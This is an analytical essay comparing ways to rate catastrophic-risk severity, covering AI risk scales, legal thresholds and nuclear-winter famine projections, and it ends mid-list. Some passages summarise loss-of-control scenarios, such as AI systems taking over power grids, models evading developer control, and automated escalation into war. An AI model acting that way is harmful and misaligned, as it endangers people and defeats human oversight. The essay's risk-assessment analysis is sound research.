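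MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's summary for a wider audience, argues that a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would be "intolerable" under most established risk frameworks. That judgment is reasonable even for the mildest events in level 5. However, it doesn't show how much of the 10% comes from disasters that kill billions, which someone deciding between pandemic defences and preventing extinction would need to know.

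### The price of a death

The rubric puts 1 million deaths and $100 billion at the same threshold, which implies an exchange rate:

$100 billion ÷ 1 million deaths = $100,000 per death

US agencies use a far higher figure when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life was $13.2 million for 2023, or 132 times as much. This figure adds up what people would pay for small reductions in risk, and is not the price of any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $132 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.2 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,600 deaths, which would count as severe rather than catastrophic on the same rubric.

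The exchange rate also varies within the rubric. Level 4 begins at 100 casualties or $100 million, which is $1 million per casualty, ten times the rate at level 5. Level 5 began at $10 billion in the pilot version, but Saeri and colleagues raised the figure because some AI-related risks, such as cybercrime, already cause more damage than that each year. Paired with 1 million deaths, the old figure would have implied only $10,000 per death. Raising it left a gap, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level 4 nor level 5.

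The official value may not be right for global disasters, because it reflects how people in a rich country trade money against tiny risks of death. Applied to 5 billion deaths, it gives $66 quadrillion, about 600 times the world's annual output, which nobody could pay. But a low value per death lets risks that mainly destroy wealth reach the top level much more easily than risks that mainly kill people. Saeri and colleagues accept that their anchors may not be equivalent, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in may belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

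### Severity and persistence, both in dollars

A monetary scale would be more useful without a $100 billion ceiling. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, used economic cost to plot scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 such scenarios, 12 of them concrete enough for a cost estimate. The plot has two axes, each from 0 to 100. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing further harm and to interrupt the harmful process it has started.

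Persistence here differs from permanence. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting a harm to stopping a row of dominoes from falling further, not to standing the fallen ones back up. An epidemic that ends within a year therefore has low persistence, even if the society it struck never recovers.

A separate axis for persistence could still distinguish a short disaster from one that nobody can stop. However, the scenarios contained too little information about duration to price it separately, so the team used the same dollar estimate for both axes. All 12 scenarios therefore lie on the diagonal, and the plot contains only one measurement of each. Stix and colleagues regard the two quantities as nearly equivalent for these scenarios, and cite evidence that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions cost more. That is plausible on average, but a brief, very destructive war and a long, slow decline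 with the same total cost would appear at the same point.

The formula for both axes is

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴).

A cost of $1 scores 0, a cost of $550 trillion scores 100, and each tenfold increase adds about 6.8 points. The first boundary is $1.4 billion, which scores 62. This is the inflation-adjusted value of the $1 billion threshold at which a 2011 US assessment of threats to the country counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. Stix and colleagues call events below this boundary "deviation" rather than loss of control. Eight of the 12 scenarios are above it and count as "bounded" loss of control, which people can eventually contain. The other four end in human extinction and count as "strict" loss of control.

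In one of the bounded scenarios, Stix and colleagues assume that an engineered pandemic kills 25% to 35% of the world's population. They follow the legal scholar Richard Posner in valuing each life at $50,000, which gives a cost of $100 trillion to $140 trillion. The midpoint, $120 trillion, scores about 95.5. The following scores for the test events use the same value per life and count only deaths.

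| Event | Cost at $50,000 per death | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, 15 million deaths | $750 billion | 80.6 |
| Nuclear war, 5 billion deaths | $250 trillion | 97.7 |
| Extinction, 8 billion deaths | $400 trillion | 99.1 |

The plot clearly separates the pandemic from the other two, which the Delphi rubric does not. But the war and extinction are only 1.4 points apart, and a factor-of-two error in the cost moves a score by 2 points, so the plot cannot reliably distinguish a war with 3 billion survivors from the end of humanity. Stix and colleagues put extinction in its own category by definition. They found no published figure for the cost at which a disaster becomes existential, and they describe the line on their plot as illustrative.

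The price put on a life also affects how smaller disasters rank. In another scenario, AI systems take over power grids and cause blackouts. Stix and colleagues assume that between 5% and 15% of electricity demand in the European Union and the United States goes unmet for three months, at a cost of $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour. The average of their low and high estimates is about $2.26 trillion, which scores 83.8. The blackouts would rank above a pandemic that kills 15 million people. If lives were valued at the US government's figure, the pandemic would cost $198 trillion and score 97.0, well above the blackouts.

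The economic proxy works best for events such as power cuts, trade disruption and cyberattacks, whose costs economists already estimate. It is also easy to check, because anyone can change an assumption and recalculate the score. But it leaves out harms that nobody knows how to price. For example, Stix and colleagues excluded the gradual loss of human influence over society because it was too uncertain for their method.

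### Colours for the chance of extinction

In *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2017) wanted to create a scale for all global risks like the Torino scale, which astronomers use to tell the public about dangerous asteroids. The scale's six colours depend mainly on the probability that a type of event will cause human extinction within the next hundred years. Each colour also corresponds to a level of preventive action from an earlier classification by Tonn and Stiefel.

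| Colour | Chance of extinction in 100 years | Example | Matching response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | Imminent | A third world war about to begin | Extreme war footing |
| Red | 10–100% | AI that people cannot control | Rationing and strict regulation |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | Full-scale nuclear war | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | Supervolcanic eruption | Major programmes, such as a carbon tax |
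| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | Asteroid impact | Minor tax incentives |
| White | Below 0.00001% | The Sun becoming a red giant | None |

Turchin and Denkenberger rate natural pandemics yellow and engineered ones orange. They rated no known risk purple when the paper appeared, but they give the Cuban missile crisis as a past example of that level of urgency.

The bottom row shows that these colours do not measure severity. The Sun's expansion will destroy all life on Earth, and the paper describes it as practically guaranteed, but it is billions of years away, so one of the most severe events on the list has the lowest colour. That is sensible for deciding where to spend money this decade, but unless the probability appears beside it, the colour is misleading for someone who wants to know how bad an outcome would be.

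Smaller disasters receive a colour because they might lead to extinction. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that any global catastrophe has at least a 1% chance of doing so, and that a collapse of civilization has a 10% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe. They put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war followed by collapse at around 10% this century. Multiplying the two figures gives

10% × 10% = 1%,

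which falls in the orange range. For a natural pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, they also estimate a probability of 10%. With a 1% chance of extinction afterwards, the result is 0.1%, at the border between yellow and orange.

The second factor in each calculation is little more than a guess, and changing it can change the colour. The paper also quotes the climate scientist Luke Oman, who estimated a chance of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 that nobody would survive the nuclear winter in the most severe scenario he and his colleagues had modelled. Replacing the 10% in the nuclear war calculation with his estimate gives a result between 0.0001% and 0.001%, which makes nuclear war green, the same colour as asteroids. Oman was estimating extinction, whereas the 10% covers any existential catastrophe, including collapse without recovery. The colour of nuclear war therefore depends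 on whether a rater counts such a collapse, although the scale's probability ranges refer to extinction.

The rating for AI also rests on judgment. A second version of the scale arranges risks in a grid by probability and size, with five sizes ranging from a global catastrophe with over 1 billion victims to the destruction of every civilization in the visible universe. In this grid, AI that does not share human goals has a probability of 1–10% and could destroy all life on Earth. Its probability alone would make it orange, but Turchin and Denkenberger rate it red and say it is widely recognized as the most serious existential risk. They allow experts to adjust a colour for severity, urgency or preventability, and set few rules for doing so. The scale can therefore be used when nobody can agree on a probability, but two people who agree on the probability may still choose different colours.

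The wide ranges are useful because experts can rarely estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster to better than a factor of ten, and a colour avoids the false precision of a figure such as 19%. The paper adds that governments would need to do much the same about an asteroid whether its chance of impact was 5% or 25%. However, the border between orange and red lies at 10%, so the paper's own scale would call for different responses to those two probabilities, a problem that every scale with bands has at its borders.

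The test events fit the colours poorly because each colour is assigned to a type of risk, not an outcome. The pandemic with 15 million deaths is too small for any column of the grid. The war with 5 billion deaths would count as a global catastrophe, or as a collapse of civilization if the survivors lost their industry and institutions. Extinction has its own column but could have any colour, depending on its cause and probability.

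### Bands that cover orders of magnitude

A scale can also rate severity and probability in separate bands. Engineers do something similar in probabilistic risk assessment, which gained prominence during the Apollo space programme and is now common in nuclear power. Assessors trace the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor's core, estimate the probability of each step and use the results to decide where safeguards would help most. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to general-purpose AI.

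Their framework starts from what the AI system can do, what specialist knowledge it has, and what tools and connections are available to it. Assessors then describe how each of these properties could lead, step by step, to harm to individuals, society or the natural world. They estimate the likelihood and severity of each pathway using standard tables with reference points for several kinds of harm, and record their evidence and assumptions. A software workbook combines the estimates into a "report card" for the system.

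Makers of aircraft systems may have to show that the probability of a catastrophic failure is below one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody can estimate the risks of advanced AI that precisely, because there is little history of failures and new versions behave differently from old ones. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore recommend coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, for both likelihood and severity. They accept less precision to cover more types of risk.

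Unlike ordinal scores, bands of this kind can be multiplied, because each one stands for a known range of quantities. Suppose a pathway would kill between 10 million and 100 million people and has a probability between 0.1% and 1%. The expected number of deaths then lies between

10 million × 0.1% = 10,000 and 100 million × 1% = 1 million.

The result spans a factor of a hundred, but it is at least a meaningful range. The range widens quickly when the pathway has many steps. If the probability of each of three steps is uncertain by a factor of ten, the probability of the whole sequence is uncertain by a factor of a thousand. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to document the uncertainty at every step, so that a later reader can see which guess affects the result most.

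Bands based on deaths stop being useful for the deadliest test events. Suppose each band covers a factor of ten (an illustration, not the framework's own table). The pandemic would then fall between 10 million and 100 million deaths, while the war and extinction would both fall between 1 billion and 10 billion and get the same rating. Narrower bands could separate them but would still rate extinction as only slightly worse than the war. The world's population limits how many people a single disaster can kill, but not how many might otherwise have lived afterwards. To show this difference, a severity table needs a separate level for permanent loss or another column for what happens to the survivors.

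An overall figure for an AI system can also mislead. If one pathway has an expected toll of 1 million deaths and ten others have 10,000 each, the total is 1.1 million, and almost all of it depends on a single uncertain estimate. Readers can see this only from the individual entries behind the report card.

### Thresholds in law and company policy

Legislators and AI companies also define "catastrophic" or "severe" harm, but they set the threshold much lower. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also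 involve certain kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI uses this definition to decide which capabilities to track. The framework's two capability levels, "High" and "Critical", depend on whether a model would make existing routes to severe harm easier or open up new ones, not on how severe the harm would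 be.

These definitions also imply very different prices for a human life.

| Definition | People | Money | Implied value per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Ćirković's upper example | 10 million deaths | $10 trillion | $1 million |
| Saeri and colleagues, level 5 | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| California's SB 53 | 50 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
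| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | 100 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | $10 million |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Roughly $100 million |

The figure for OpenAI uses 2,000 people and $200 billion as an example. The two state laws imply values close to the official US value of a statistical life, especially since they count serious injuries as well as deaths. The thresholds for global disasters imply much lower values. This difference has little effect on a law in which meeting either threshold is enough, but it matters a great deal on a scale that converts every harm into money.

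Low thresholds suit rules meant to prevent disasters. A developer can investigate an incident with 50 victims, report it and correct the fault. If the law applied only to risks of a million deaths, companies could argue that most incidents and weaknesses in their safeguards fell outside it, and regulators would have no comparable past event to cite in response. Smaller failures can also be early warnings of larger ones, as Stix and colleagues point out about AI systems that deviate from instructions without doing much damage. The thresholds have no upper limit, so a rule that covers a risk of 50 deaths also covers a risk of 5 billion.

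Emergency planners work with similar figures. The US assessment from which Stix and colleagues took their lower boundary counted earthquakes, floods and hurricanes as national-level events once they caused more than $100 million in direct losses. But a US federal statute defines a global catastrophic risk without a number, as one that could significantly harm or set back civilization worldwide. That definition is closer to what researchers mean by the term, but a company or a court would find it hard to apply.

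A threshold like this works well for deciding whether a duty applies, as long as the numbers are exact. "More than 50 people" leaves less room for argument than "thousands". Wisakanto and colleagues criticize company safety frameworks in general for lacking quantified thresholds that would prevent loose interpretation.

A threshold cannot be used to compare disasters above it. All three test events exceed California's threshold for deaths, the pandemic by a factor of 300,000. However, a pandemic with a natural origin would not count, because the law covers only incidents that involve an advanced AI model. Gradual harms, such as the mass unemployment in Martin's "Let Them Eat Cake", may not count either, because they may never produce a single incident with 50 victims.

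## What the worst projections of nuclear war say

One of the test events above, a nuclear war that kills 5 billion people, is close to a published projection. Xia and colleagues (2022, *Nature Food*) estimated how much food each country would have left after nuclear wars of six sizes. In the largest, the explosions kill 360 million people, and more than 5 billion then have too little food to survive. Famine kills about fifteen times as many people as the bombs do, so the projection depends mainly on what happens to smoke, sunlight and harvests after the fighting.

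A rater has to decide whether to count deaths from famine. The 360 million blast deaths are about 5% of the world's population, below the threshold of 10% killed that some authors use for a global catastrophe. Adding the famine deaths puts the war far above that threshold. Benton (2026), in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100*, reports that a commission of 37 experts set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* counted nuclear famine as part of nuclear conflict. The commission compared 17 threats by the years of healthy life that could be lost to them between 2025 and 2100, and nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI ranked highest.

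### From burning cities to failed harvests

The heat from a nuclear explosion can start fires kilometres away, and the blast wave starts more by wrecking buildings. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress requested, describes what happens next. The fires can give off many times more material than the mushroom cloud contains. If there is enough fuel and the weather is favourable, separate fires may merge into a firestorm, with a powerful column of hot air rising from its centre. With less fuel, the wind is more likely to drive the fire forward in a line.

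The height the smoke reaches matters as much as its quantity. Rain and settling remove soot from the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, within days or weeks, but soot can remain in the stratosphere above it for years. Sunlight also heats the dark particles, which makes the smoke rise further.

Once in the stratosphere, the soot spreads around the world and blocks part of the sunlight. Land cools quickly and the oceans more slowly. Rainfall patterns change within two weeks, and damage to the ozone layer lets in more ultraviolet light. Crops ripen late or die of cold, especially in the far north.

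Volcanic eruptions have caused milder versions of this. After Tambora erupted in Indonesia in 1815, crops failed as far away as New England, where farmers sold animals they could no longer feed and people ate fish they had previously disliked. The cooling was smaller than in any of the wars that Xia and colleagues modelled.

### Six wars and their tolls

Xia and colleagues used climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes, would affect food supplies. Five of the amounts represent wars between India and Pakistan. The sixth represents a war between Russia and the United States with its allies, in which weapons also hit China. Yields are in kilotons, each equal to 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb's yield was about 15 kilotons.

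| War | Weapons on urban targets | Yield of each (kilotons) | Soot (million tonnes) | Blast deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 | 15 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 | 15 | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 | 50 | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 250 | 100 | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
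| India–Pakistan | 500 | 100 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| US–Russia | 4,400 | 100 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Average temperatures over the world's croplands fall by up to 1.5 °C in the smallest war and up to 14.8 °C in the largest. For comparison, the whole planet was about 5 °C cooler during the last ice age than it is now. In the smallest war, the main crops provide 7% fewer calories over the first five years, a larger drop than any since UN records began in 1961. In the largest war, the loss reaches about 90% in the third and fourth years.

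Countries far from the fighting can lose more food than the countries at war. If a war in South Asia produces 27 million tonnes of soot, Russia has 81% less food in the second year and China 60% less, while India has slightly more than before. These figures leave out bomb damage and radioactive contamination, which in India and Pakistan would probably matter more than the weather. After a US–Russia war, the food supply falls by about 99% in the United States, Russia and China. Australia does much better because its spring wheat still grows well in the model, although Xia and colleagues expect refugees to arrive from hungrier countries.

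The death tolls rest on several assumptions about how people respond:

- International trade in food stops completely.
- People eat all stored food in the first year.
- Half of the grain that now feeds livestock goes to people instead.
- Farmers keep growing the same crops on the same land.

Xia and colleagues then count how many people each country could feed at 1,911 kilocalories a day, and assume that everyone else gets nothing and dies. In a country with half the food it needs, half the population survives. If that country shared its food equally, everyone would starve on about 955 kilocalories a day, so this rule gives a lower toll. The table also uses the livestock policy with the fewest deaths. The study could therefore have given a figure higher than 5.3 billion for a world without trade.

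The figure of 5.3 billion is also based on the population in 2010, when the countries in the study had 6.7 billion people. It is about 80% of that total, and the same share of 8 billion would be 6.4 billion. Adding the two columns of deaths would be a mistake, because Xia and colleagues did not subtract the people killed by the explosions before calculating how many would go hungry.

These results come from one climate model, one crop model and one fishery model, with a single simulation for each war that produces more than 5 million tonnes of soot. Most crop models were made for present or warmer climates, so it is uncertain how well they work in sudden, severe cold. Other climate models have given very similar results for the atmospheric effects of 5 and 150 million tonnes, but the amount of soot is an input to these models, so their agreement is not evidence that a war would put that much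 into the atmosphere.

### The dispute over soot

Xia and colleagues took their amounts of soot from earlier papers instead of simulating burning cities themselves. Those papers came from a group including Alan Robock and Brian Toon, who both also worked on the 2022 study. In *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007), Robock and colleagues had modelled a regional war with 100 Hiroshima-size bombs dropped on cities in the subtropics. The bombs made up less than 0.03% of the explosive power of the world's arsenals, but the model showed significant cooling and reduced rainfall for years. Robock and colleagues attributed this to the large amount of fuel in modern cities and to strong subtropical sunlight, which lifts the smoke high into the stratosphere.

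Reisner and colleagues (2018) at Los Alamos National Laboratory reached a very different result for the same kind of war in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*. They modelled the fireballs, the spread of the fires and the rise of the smoke, and then the effects on the global climate. In their simulation, most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to wash it out. Temperature changes were limited and brief, mainly around the Arctic, and there was no nuclear winter.

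*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares the Los Alamos work with a conflicting 2014 study and attributes their different results to two inputs, the source of the soot and the kind of fire. A firestorm in a dense city centre could send smoke into the stratosphere, but a weaker fire that moves with the wind might not.

A third model supports the view that the climate effect depends mainly on the fuel. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* simulates individual fire plumes from one hundred 15-kiloton weapons, then calculates the climate response. According to ZME Science, fires in dense urban areas cooled the world by 1 to 1.5 °C in this model, while suburban fires had little or no effect. Both camps could therefore be right about the fires they simulated, but it is unclear which kind of fire a real attack would cause.

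Fuel also explains why soot need not rise in proportion to the number of weapons. In the worst India–Pakistan war, 500 weapons produce 47 million tonnes of soot, or 94,000 tonnes per weapon. In the US–Russia war, 4,400 weapons of the same yield produce 150 million tonnes, or 34,000 tonnes per weapon, probably because many hit places with less to burn.

Xia and colleagues point to wildfires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20, whose smoke absorbed sunlight, rose high into the stratosphere and stayed there for months. These fires are good evidence that sunlight can lift smoke this way, but they put at most 20,000 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, 250 times less than the smallest war in the table. Forests are also a poor guide to how cities of concrete and steel burn.

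The Los Alamos result is also hard to extend to a much larger war with thousands of 100-kiloton weapons, because Reisner and colleagues modelled an exchange between India and Pakistan. In a forum discussion of *A non alarmist model of nuclear winter*, one participant argues that about 100 firestorms could be enough for a serious nuclear winter, and that a large war might well cause that many even if most explosions did not start one. According to the discussion, Nagasaki had no firestorm because of local conditions and where the bomb fell. The estimate of 100 firestorms is informal, but the argument is a fair objection to applying the Los Alamos finding to every nuclear war.

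This dispute affects a severity rating more than most disagreements about numbers do. On the dollar scale of Stix and colleagues, 360 million blast deaths would score about 90, and 5 billion deaths would score 97.7. Someone who thinks little soot would reach the stratosphere could reasonably choose the lower score, unless they think other causes of famine, such as the end of trade, would be likely to kill billions.

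### What the National Academies concluded

The National Academies' report used classified information to examine how researchers model the smoke from nuclear fires, then reviewed the public science on everything that follows. It did not declare either camp right. It included no modelling of its own, gave no death toll and did not link particular wars to particular outcomes. Fallout was outside its remit.

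The committee found that fires and emissions were among the least certain steps. Researchers know little about how much fuel modern cities contain, how rubble burns, or how much of the smoke would wash out in rain. Past city fires may be poor guides because building materials and fire safety have changed. The committee also found large uncertainties in the later steps, which involve food systems, health and human behaviour. Uncertainty grows with each step because each depends on the one before it.

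The committee proposed four wars as starting points for future models, using 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It judged that a country would be more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it, and asked for scenarios with a realistic mix of urban and other targets. The largest war that Xia and colleagues modeled uses 4,400 weapons on urban targets alone, more than twice the committee's largest total.

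A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If soot fell in proportion to the number of warheads, a war with 2,000 of them would produce

150 million × 2,000/4,400 ≈ 68 million tonnes,

which lies between the scenarios with 2.5 billion and 5.3 billion people without food. If each warhead also produced half as much soot, the total would be about 34 million tonnes. That lies between the scenarios with 1.4 billion and 2.1 billion. Neither change requires Los Alamos to be right about firestorms, yet together they cut the projected toll by more than half. The actual relationship would not be so simple, since the first 2,000 warheads might hit the most flammable targets, or might be aimed mostly at military sites in open country.

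Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that committee members said at the report's release that research should focus less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes". This is sound advice for estimating what a nuclear war would probably do. The figure of 5.3 billion is still useful for rating the extreme case, as long as nobody presents it as the expected result of any nuclear war.

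To narrow the uncertainty, the committee recommended that different teams run their models on the same inputs and compare the results, as climate scientists have done for decades. For soot, such a comparison could show how much of the dispute comes from assumptions about fuel and how much from the fire models.

### How food adaptation changes the toll

The end of food trade accounts for many of the projected deaths. By Xia and colleagues' figures, stopping that trade without a war would leave about 5% of people, roughly 350 million, without enough to eat. That is more than the 255 million in their smallest war scenario, which assumes people eat some of the grain now fed to animals.

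If countries shared food equally across the world, many more people would survive. After a war that produced 5 million tonnes of soot, there would be enough food for everyone even if farmers raised livestock as usual. With 16 million tonnes, households would also have to halve their food waste, from 20% to 10%. With 47 million tonnes, everyone could still eat if all the crops now fed to livestock went to people and nobody wasted any food. If trade stopped instead, that war would leave 2.5 billion people without food.

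Equal sharing after a nuclear war is very unlikely. More than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020, even though the world produced more than enough food for everyone. But the comparison shows that in wars producing up to 47 million tonnes of soot, the projected deaths result from unequal distribution as well as failed harvests. In the largest war, there would be too little food for everyone even if it were shared equally. Global food supply falls by 77% under the livestock policy used for the death tolls, and eating all the food that households now waste would save about 260 million of the 5.3 billion people projected to die.

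Feeding more people after the largest war would require new sources of food. Researchers have proposed seaweed, mushrooms, protein from bacteria that feed on gas, and sugar from converted paper mills, along with greenhouses and crops that tolerate cold. Xia and colleagues left all of these out of their projections. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), an organization that studies such foods, contributed to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, an overview written for a UN panel.

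*Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* uses the 150-million-tonne scenario to plan balanced diets from foods that people could still produce. The paper lists several things that could disrupt these plans, including damage to industry and energy supplies, broken trade links and counterproductive policies. The diets would therefore lower the death toll only if factories, fuel and transport keep working somewhere, and if governments act before stored food runs out. Xia and colleagues doubt that farmers and industry could make all the necessary changes in time for the second year, though they expect rationing to make stocks last longer.

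A single country can also plan for its own survival. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines which crops could feed New Zealand under several levels of soot, including none. The study assumes that all trade ends, even with Australia, and ignores food awaiting export, most of it milk powder and frozen meat. These assumptions are cautious because New Zealand normally exports so much food. A plan that works there may not help a densely populated country that depends on imports.

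Wider disruption could instead raise the toll. *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, warns that even a limited exchange could cause failures in water, power, finance and government far from the explosions. Xia and colleagues' calculations leave out shortages of fuel and fertilizer, damage from ultraviolet light and the loss of pollinating insects. Their toll is therefore too low if farming breaks down for reasons other than the weather, but too high if new foods arrive quickly. Nobody has good evidence on which error is larger.

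### Why the date of a projection matters

The "worst current projection" has to be based on today's arsenals as well as today's science. Nine countries held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026 (Kristensen and Korda, *World nuclear forces*, 2026), less than a fifth of the peak of over 70,000 in the 1980s. Some early studies of nuclear winter assumed that countries would use tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, so a severity score based on those studies would describe a war that is no longer possible.

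| Warheads in January 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Total inventory | 12,187 |
| Military stockpiles, for potential use | 9,745 |
| Deployed with operational forces | 4,012 |
| On high alert | 2,100–2,200 |

The high-alert figure comes from *World nuclear forces* (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's summary of the same chapter. The 4,400 weapons in the largest war that Xia and colleagues modeled are 45% of the military stockpiles, close to the share that the National Academies' committee considered likely. They are also more than all nine countries have deployed, so the combatants would have to bring some out of storage. A surprise attack with only the weapons on high alert would use about half as many.

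Military stockpiles grew by roughly 130 warheads during 2025, although the total number of warheads is far below the Cold War peak. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. According to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026), strategic arsenals now have no binding limits for the first time since 1972. The United States and Russia could deploy more of their stored warheads without breaking a treaty. The worst-case projection would then need revising even if the science stayed the same.

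The newer treaty banning nuclear weapons does not bind the nine countries that have them. None of the nine attended its first review conference, which ended in December 2026, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. The 75 member countries called for human control of nuclear weapons and warned that using AI in command and early-warning systems is dangerous, a concern about how likely a war is rather than how severe it would be.

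The UN General Assembly voted in December 2024 to create an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* lists 21 experts, in fields from atmospheric science to economics, whose report is due in 2027. NTI notes that the panel also had to present interim results to the General Assembly in 2025 and 2026, on a very tight budget. Nakamitsu (2026), the UN's head of disarmament, explained the need for the panel in *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel*, but gave no findings or estimates of deaths. She said that the previous UN study did not consider how even a limited war could disrupt a highly interconnected world economy.

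A scientific workshop in June 2026 also discussed those indirect effects. Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) uses the panel's term "cascading" for supply-chain breakdown and other knock-on effects. The workshop also discussed cooling greater than that of the last ice age in some scenarios with a lot of soot, and fish losses that would make it harder to replace failed crops.

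### The range of published estimates

CISAC's *Drell Lecture 2026* (2026), an announcement of a lecture by Toon, gives a range for deaths in a nuclear war from zero to everyone on Earth. Deaths from explosions are fairly easy to calculate, while those from environmental change and social breakdown are hard to predict but could be ten times higher.

The table below shows where the main estimates fall within that range. All the numbers come from Xia and colleagues. The first "few or none" entry is inferred from the small climate effect that Reisner and colleagues found, and the second from the calculation that sharing food equally could feed everyone. Both entries leave out deaths from fallout and from the collapse of services. Whether the survivors of the worst case could rebuild is a separate question.

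| Estimate | War | Blast deaths | Famine deaths | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, little cooling | India–Pakistan, 100 weapons | 27 million | Few or none | Most soot stays low enough for rain to remove it |
| Low, with cooling | India–Pakistan, 100 weapons | 27 million | 255 million | 5 million tonnes of soot reach the stratosphere and trade stops |
| Middle, food shared | India–Pakistan, 500 weapons | 164 million | Few or none | The world shares food equally, eats its animal feed and wastes nothing |
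| Middle, no trade | India–Pakistan, 500 weapons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 47 million tonnes of soot reach the stratosphere and each country keeps its own food |
| Worst | US–Russia, 4,400 weapons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 150 million tonnes of soot reach the stratosphere, trade stops and no new foods replace lost crops |

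## Why such a war is not the worst case overall

Martin gives "Catalytic Conflict" a severity score of 7 out of 10 and describes it as about as severe as the worst current projections of nuclear war. Such a war could kill most people alive, but the scale has three points above it for worse outcomes. "The 60 Second War" scores 9 because its weapons are worse than nuclear ones. The difference between the scores depends largely on what survivors could do afterwards.

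### Martin's reasons for a 7 and a 9

In "Catalytic Conflict", an automated monitoring system mistakes a Russian military exercise for a drone attack, and NATO's leaders order a pre-emptive strike. Russia's forces retreat and use tactical nuclear weapons to stop NATO's advance. Both sides then escalate until they have fired their full arsenals. AI speeds up the war but adds no weapon more destructive than existing ones.

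Martin gives several reasons for scoring nuclear war high. A full-scale exchange would be catastrophic for people and the environment, would do lasting damage, and might permanently impair civilization. Ozone loss could devastate food chains. Even a regional war could kill millions, and afterwards more countries might acquire nuclear weapons or feel freer to use them. But he notes that the environmental damage depends on targets, yields and firestorms, and that more precise weapons might reduce the immediate deaths. He adds that people and nature have proved resilient, and that shelters could preserve the knowledge needed to rebuild.

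Martin concludes from this that extinction would not be inevitable. That is a weak claim, since an outcome can be likely without being inevitable. Justifying a score of 7 rather than 9 requires better evidence about resilience than his few sentences provide.

"The 60 Second War" begins when China invades Taiwan and the United States defends it. Automated systems escalate the fighting faster than anyone can follow, drones spread lethal bioweapons, and cyberattacks disable infrastructure. Martin rates the war a 9 because it "directly causes extinction or global catastrophe". He stipulates that it is far worse than a nuclear war and has a high chance of ending civilization or humanity. His rating also reflects the war's speed, which would make it hard to stop. Some bands of survivors remain, but he says the population falls "below replacement levels", presumably meaning that too few people are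 left to sustain their numbers. Their slim chance of survival probably explains why the score is not 10.

The severity score of 9 follows from the story's premise, because Martin asks readers to imagine weapons that can make the Earth uninhabitable. Whether anyone could or would build them affects the plausibility score, which is 4. The 7 is a judgement about existing weapons, so evidence can count for or against it. In his discussion of "The 60 Second War", Martin says that a nuclear war alone probably does not threaten extinction through nuclear winter, though he allows some doubt.

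He refers readers to an 80,000 Hours interview, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, next to the rating of 9. As its title suggests, the interview better supports placing nuclear war below the top of the scale than the specific rating of 9.

### The argument and its numbers

Spelled out in full, the case for scoring nuclear war below the top has five steps:

1. The worst projections leave more than a billion people alive.
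2. These people would live in many separate places, so later setbacks would be unlikely to kill them all.
3. They or their descendants could rebuild.
4. The loss would therefore probably not be permanent.
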